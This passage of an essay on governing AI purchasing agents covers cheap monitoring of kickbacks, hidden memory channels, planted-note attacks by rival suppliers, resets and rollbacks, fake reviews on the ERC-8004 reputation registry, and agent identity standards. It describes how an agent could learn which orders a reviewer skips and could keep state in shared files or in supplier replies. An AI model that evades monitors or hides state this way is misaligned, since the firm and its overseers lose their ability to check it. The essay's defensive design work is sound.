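Someone still has to make the comparison. In the kickback example, the operator stayed honest only if the firm caught at least 56% of kickbacks. If a person's check costs 1 per order, checking 60 of the week's 100 orders would cost 60, six times what the firm pays the operator. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents could do such monitoring at very low cost, making some arrangements practical that were attractive only in theory. If a second model could check an order for 0.02, checking all 100 would cost 2, and the model would then need to catch only 56% of the inflated orders. The second model should preferably not be a copy of the first.

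The agent should not see the whole record. It may need to know that the firm rejected an order and why, but it does not need the list of orders the reviewer opened, and it could use that list to work out which ones the reviewer skips.

### Storage that nobody calls memory

An agent can carry information between sessions without a memory feature, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board. It can also store information in comments in shared code, draft documents, calendar entries and file names.

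The purchasing agent could even store information with a supplier. If it writes "we value this relationship and intend to continue it" to Supplier A, the supplier's next reply will probably quote the sentence, and in a later session the agent will read it as the firm's position. The firm cannot prevent this without stopping the agent from writing to suppliers.

Microsoft's guidance on securing agents treats instruction files and AI-written notes as persistent context and recommends screening them for hidden attacks before they reach the model. Such screening would catch some planted commands, but it would probably let through the sentence about valuing Supplier A, which is polite, ordinary and possibly true.

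A firm can at least find out which channels exist by having the agent write a harmless, unusual phrase everywhere it has permission to write, ending the session, and searching everything that later sessions read for that phrase. Any place where the phrase turned up would be part of the agent's memory, even if the firm didn't call it that. The firm could then make some of these places read-only, copy the contents of the rest into the outside record, and repeat the test whenever it connected the agent to a new program.

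The design therefore limits what an agent carries forward but cannot eliminate it. It works best for agents with few connections and worst for a programming agent, because later sessions read its finished work.

### When to reset, and what to keep

Clearing the agent's notes on a schedule is expensive. If each reset led to mistakes costing 50, as in the earlier example, resetting every four weeks would cost 12.5 a week, more than the 10 a week the firm pays the operator. Resetting every 13 weeks would cost about 4 a week, but a bad note could spread for up to three months before it was cleared.

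The firm can avoid this choice by making each reset cheaper. If a file of confirmed facts survived the reset and prevented four-fifths of the mistakes, a reset every four weeks would cost 2.5 a week, plus the cost of checking the file. The firm would still lose knowledge that is hard to confirm, such as a suspicion that a supplier is running out of money. It could keep a few notes of this kind with expiry dates and have someone decide whether to renew them.

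A rollback is more selective because it restores the memory to an earlier state. Microsoft recommends labelling each entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. It also recommends logging whenever anyone creates, reads, changes or deletes an entry, and keeping enough history to reverse any damage. If the firm discovered Supplier C's planted note, it could look up which sessions had read it, delete what those sessions saved, including any lessons the agent had derived from the note, and keep the notes from all other sessions.

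But someone has to notice a problem before they can roll it back. Rollbacks therefore work well alongside occasional scheduled resets, which also deal with problems that people miss.

A milder measure is to suspend memory updates, which *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) includes among the ways to respond when risk builds up over many interactions. The agent would keep using its existing notes but save nothing new while someone investigated. This would preserve useful knowledge and stop a bad aim from producing more notes, but the existing notes would still affect the agent's choices.

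Microsoft says these measures make software more complicated and retrieval slower, and that keeping long logs conflicts with storing as little personal data as possible. Its guidance reports no tests of how much the measures reduce harm, so the tests of individual defences against planted memories are better evidence on that question.

### Reasons to let an agent remember more

The experiments described earlier mostly looked for harm, but some of the things an agent remembers make it safer.

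Corrections are the obvious case for automatic memory. Suppose a manager tells the agent on Monday never to pay Supplier B in advance. If the agent forgets, it may pay in advance on Tuesday. The manager could add the rule to the agent's instructions, but people correct an assistant many times a week and will not stop to write each correction down. An agent that saves corrections automatically will probably retain more of the firm's limits than one that relies on its manager to record them.

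This suggests a rule under which the agent saves new limits on its own conduct at once, but needs approval to save a note that relaxes a limit. The rule would block Supplier C's false note about advance payment. But a rival could still plant a limit against buying from Supplier A, and too many saved refusals can make an agent turn down ordinary work. Limits that single out a supplier should therefore also need a person's approval. Because a note cannot enforce anything, the payment software should enforce the most important limits.

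Forgetting also helps a persistent attacker. Suppose Supplier C's planted text has a 3% chance of working each time, and Supplier C tries once a month. Its chance of succeeding at least once in a year is about 31%:

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

If anyone keeps a record of the first failed attempt, the firm can stop dealing with Supplier C after a month. The impostor who fooled Ash by switching to another channel also benefited from the lack of such a record. The firm can put these warnings in the confirmed file, so the need for them is a reason to share information between sessions, but not necessarily to give the agent a private memory.

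Investigators need a continuous record more than the agent does. To find out why the agent paid an invoice in January, they need the notes it had read at the time, not the ones it has now. A reset should therefore move notes to an archive that the agent cannot read, instead of destroying them. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that safety checks on agents with memory should cover whole sequences of interactions, because a sequence can become unsafe even when each step looks acceptable. Such checks are impossible if the firm has deleted its records of the earlier steps.

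A visible notebook might also be safer than a ban. An agent that has an approved place for notes has less reason to leave them somewhere unexpected, and people can read what it writes. The benefit depends on somebody reading the notes promptly, and nobody did so with the notebook Anthropic's agents shared.

These are good reasons to keep more information, but a record that the firm controls meets most of these needs. The main reasons for a private memory that the agent edits freely are that it is convenient and makes the agent more useful. That may be enough for a low-risk job such as arranging meetings.

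### When the record is wrong

An outside record can discipline an operator only if it is roughly accurate. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for information about how well agents perform, and justified worry that developers will game the benchmarks. The purchasing firm's own audits can be inaccurate for a different reason, because the firm can make honest mistakes.

Take the cheap check of all 100 weekly orders, and suppose it wrongly reports a kickback in one honest order out of 1,000. The chance of at least one false report in a week is

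1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

At a discount factor of 0.9, an honest operator did better by taking the kickback once its weekly chance of undeserved dismissal exceeded about 7%. This very accurate check would still produce a false report in about 10% of weeks, so dismissing the operator on a single automated report would give an honest operator a reason to cheat. A person should therefore review the evidence before the firm acts, and the operator should be able to reply. The firm would have about one false report to examine every ten weeks.

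The firm may also have reasons to falsify the record, for example to avoid paying a bonus. A third party that kept dated copies could show whether someone had later changed an entry, but not whether the original entry was true.

### What a public record is worth today

A firm choosing an operator it hasn't worked with before has to rely on what others report. The blockchain standard ERC-8004 is meant for this situation, and it has had enough use to show how a public record of feedback works in practice.

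Most of the names have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, found that about 95% of some 34,000 agents had no clients.

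The registrations had received about 155,000 pieces of feedback. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came without evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Reviewers might have dealt with an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked at payments on Base. Only 6.2% of the reviewers there had sent any payment of the type that agents usually receive through x402, a system for automatic online payments.

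The software stops an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can easily fake a review from a second account. Where feedback used a scale of 0 to 100, one extra top rating was enough to raise the median agent's score to 90. On Base, that rating cost about a quarter of a US cent. The median agent there had received 70 cents in payments, so there was little to steal, but the fake rating cost less than a two-hundredth of that.

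To find out how common fake reviews were, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers who shared a funding source, who made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source does not prove that one person controls the accounts, since a company might pay the starting costs of many genuine users. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents and gave them similar scores with the same labels, which looks automated. Without the flagged feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback.

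Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspicious reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A rival could do much more damage, because the standard sets almost no limit on the size of a rating and its built-in summary is a plain average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and the researchers calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. An honest operator has less reason to protect a reputation it could lose this way.

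A record also doesn't reliably stay with whoever earned it. Owners can transfer the identity tokens, and one platform's account had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to other addresses. The platform appears to have been giving accounts to its customers, but a dishonest operator could use the same feature to buy an identity with a good history. A developer writing in *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has one agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each. Nothing on any of the blockchains proves that the three identities belong together, so misconduct under one need not damage the other two.

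ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, which is the part of the standard most like the firm's own audits. Xiong and colleagues found no such registry running on the main networks, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) had earlier found it barely in use.

The standard is young. Its designers expected others to build services that filter the reviews, and never meant the plain average to measure trust. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether fake reviews had caused anyone to lose money. The results show that a firm cannot rely on these scores now, but several of the faults look fixable. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of payment with each review, using medians instead of averages, making influence cost more when more money is at stake, and limiting the influence of each person or company instead of each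 account. The last recommendation agrees with the theory of cheap names.

Until then, a firm can limit how much it risks on the basis of a reputation score. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer whose software bases payments directly on reputation could lose any amount, because the reputation system doesn't cap losses. Capping the size of first orders from an unfamiliar operator would help. Capping later orders would help too, because a larger order can tempt even an operator with a genuinely good record to cheat.

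### Government standards and short-lived names

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how organisations should identify agents. It sought views on tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, ways to trace those actions back to a person's authorisation, and whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

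The answers matter for accountability because many agents have no identity of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on the responses, describes people sharing their passwords with agents. The firm's log then shows an employee's name whether the employee or the agent placed the order. NIST recommends giving each agent a unique identifier tied to the user or system that operates it. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, since people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. The confirmed-facts file would have this problem if the agent proposed 50 additions a day.

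Security specialists often want identities that expire quickly, which seems to conflict with the lasting name that reputation requires. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry proposal, would give each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a digital signature of its current code and model. Other systems would recheck this identity before every critical operation. A stolen credential would soon be useless.

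The conflict disappears if the reputation belongs to the operator. Similarly, a company can issue new security passes every morning and still keep one file on the contractor who sends the workers. Each short-lived identity would have to name the responsible operator, and the outside record would list its results under that operator's name. Suppliers could also tell from the signature when the model behind an account had changed. They could then keep trusting the operator to pay its debts while treating the new model as unproven.

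None of this is in general use. NIST's project at first covers only agents inside organisations, leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It therefore excludes, for now, an unknown seller's agent on a marketplace, where a firm most needs a reliable name. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments and calls the project "potential". NIST has also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said the government itself had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies.

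Better identification can also reduce the privacy of the people behind the agents. After an internet standards meeting where tracing delegated authority was on the agenda, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what that means for the people they act for. If suppliers could all follow the purchasing agent under one permanent name, they could work out what the firm was buying, from whom and how urgently. A registrar could limit this by recording which company is behind each identity and revealing it only in a dispute. Suppliers would see enough of the agent's history to decide whether to trade, and a court could still find the company that owed them money.
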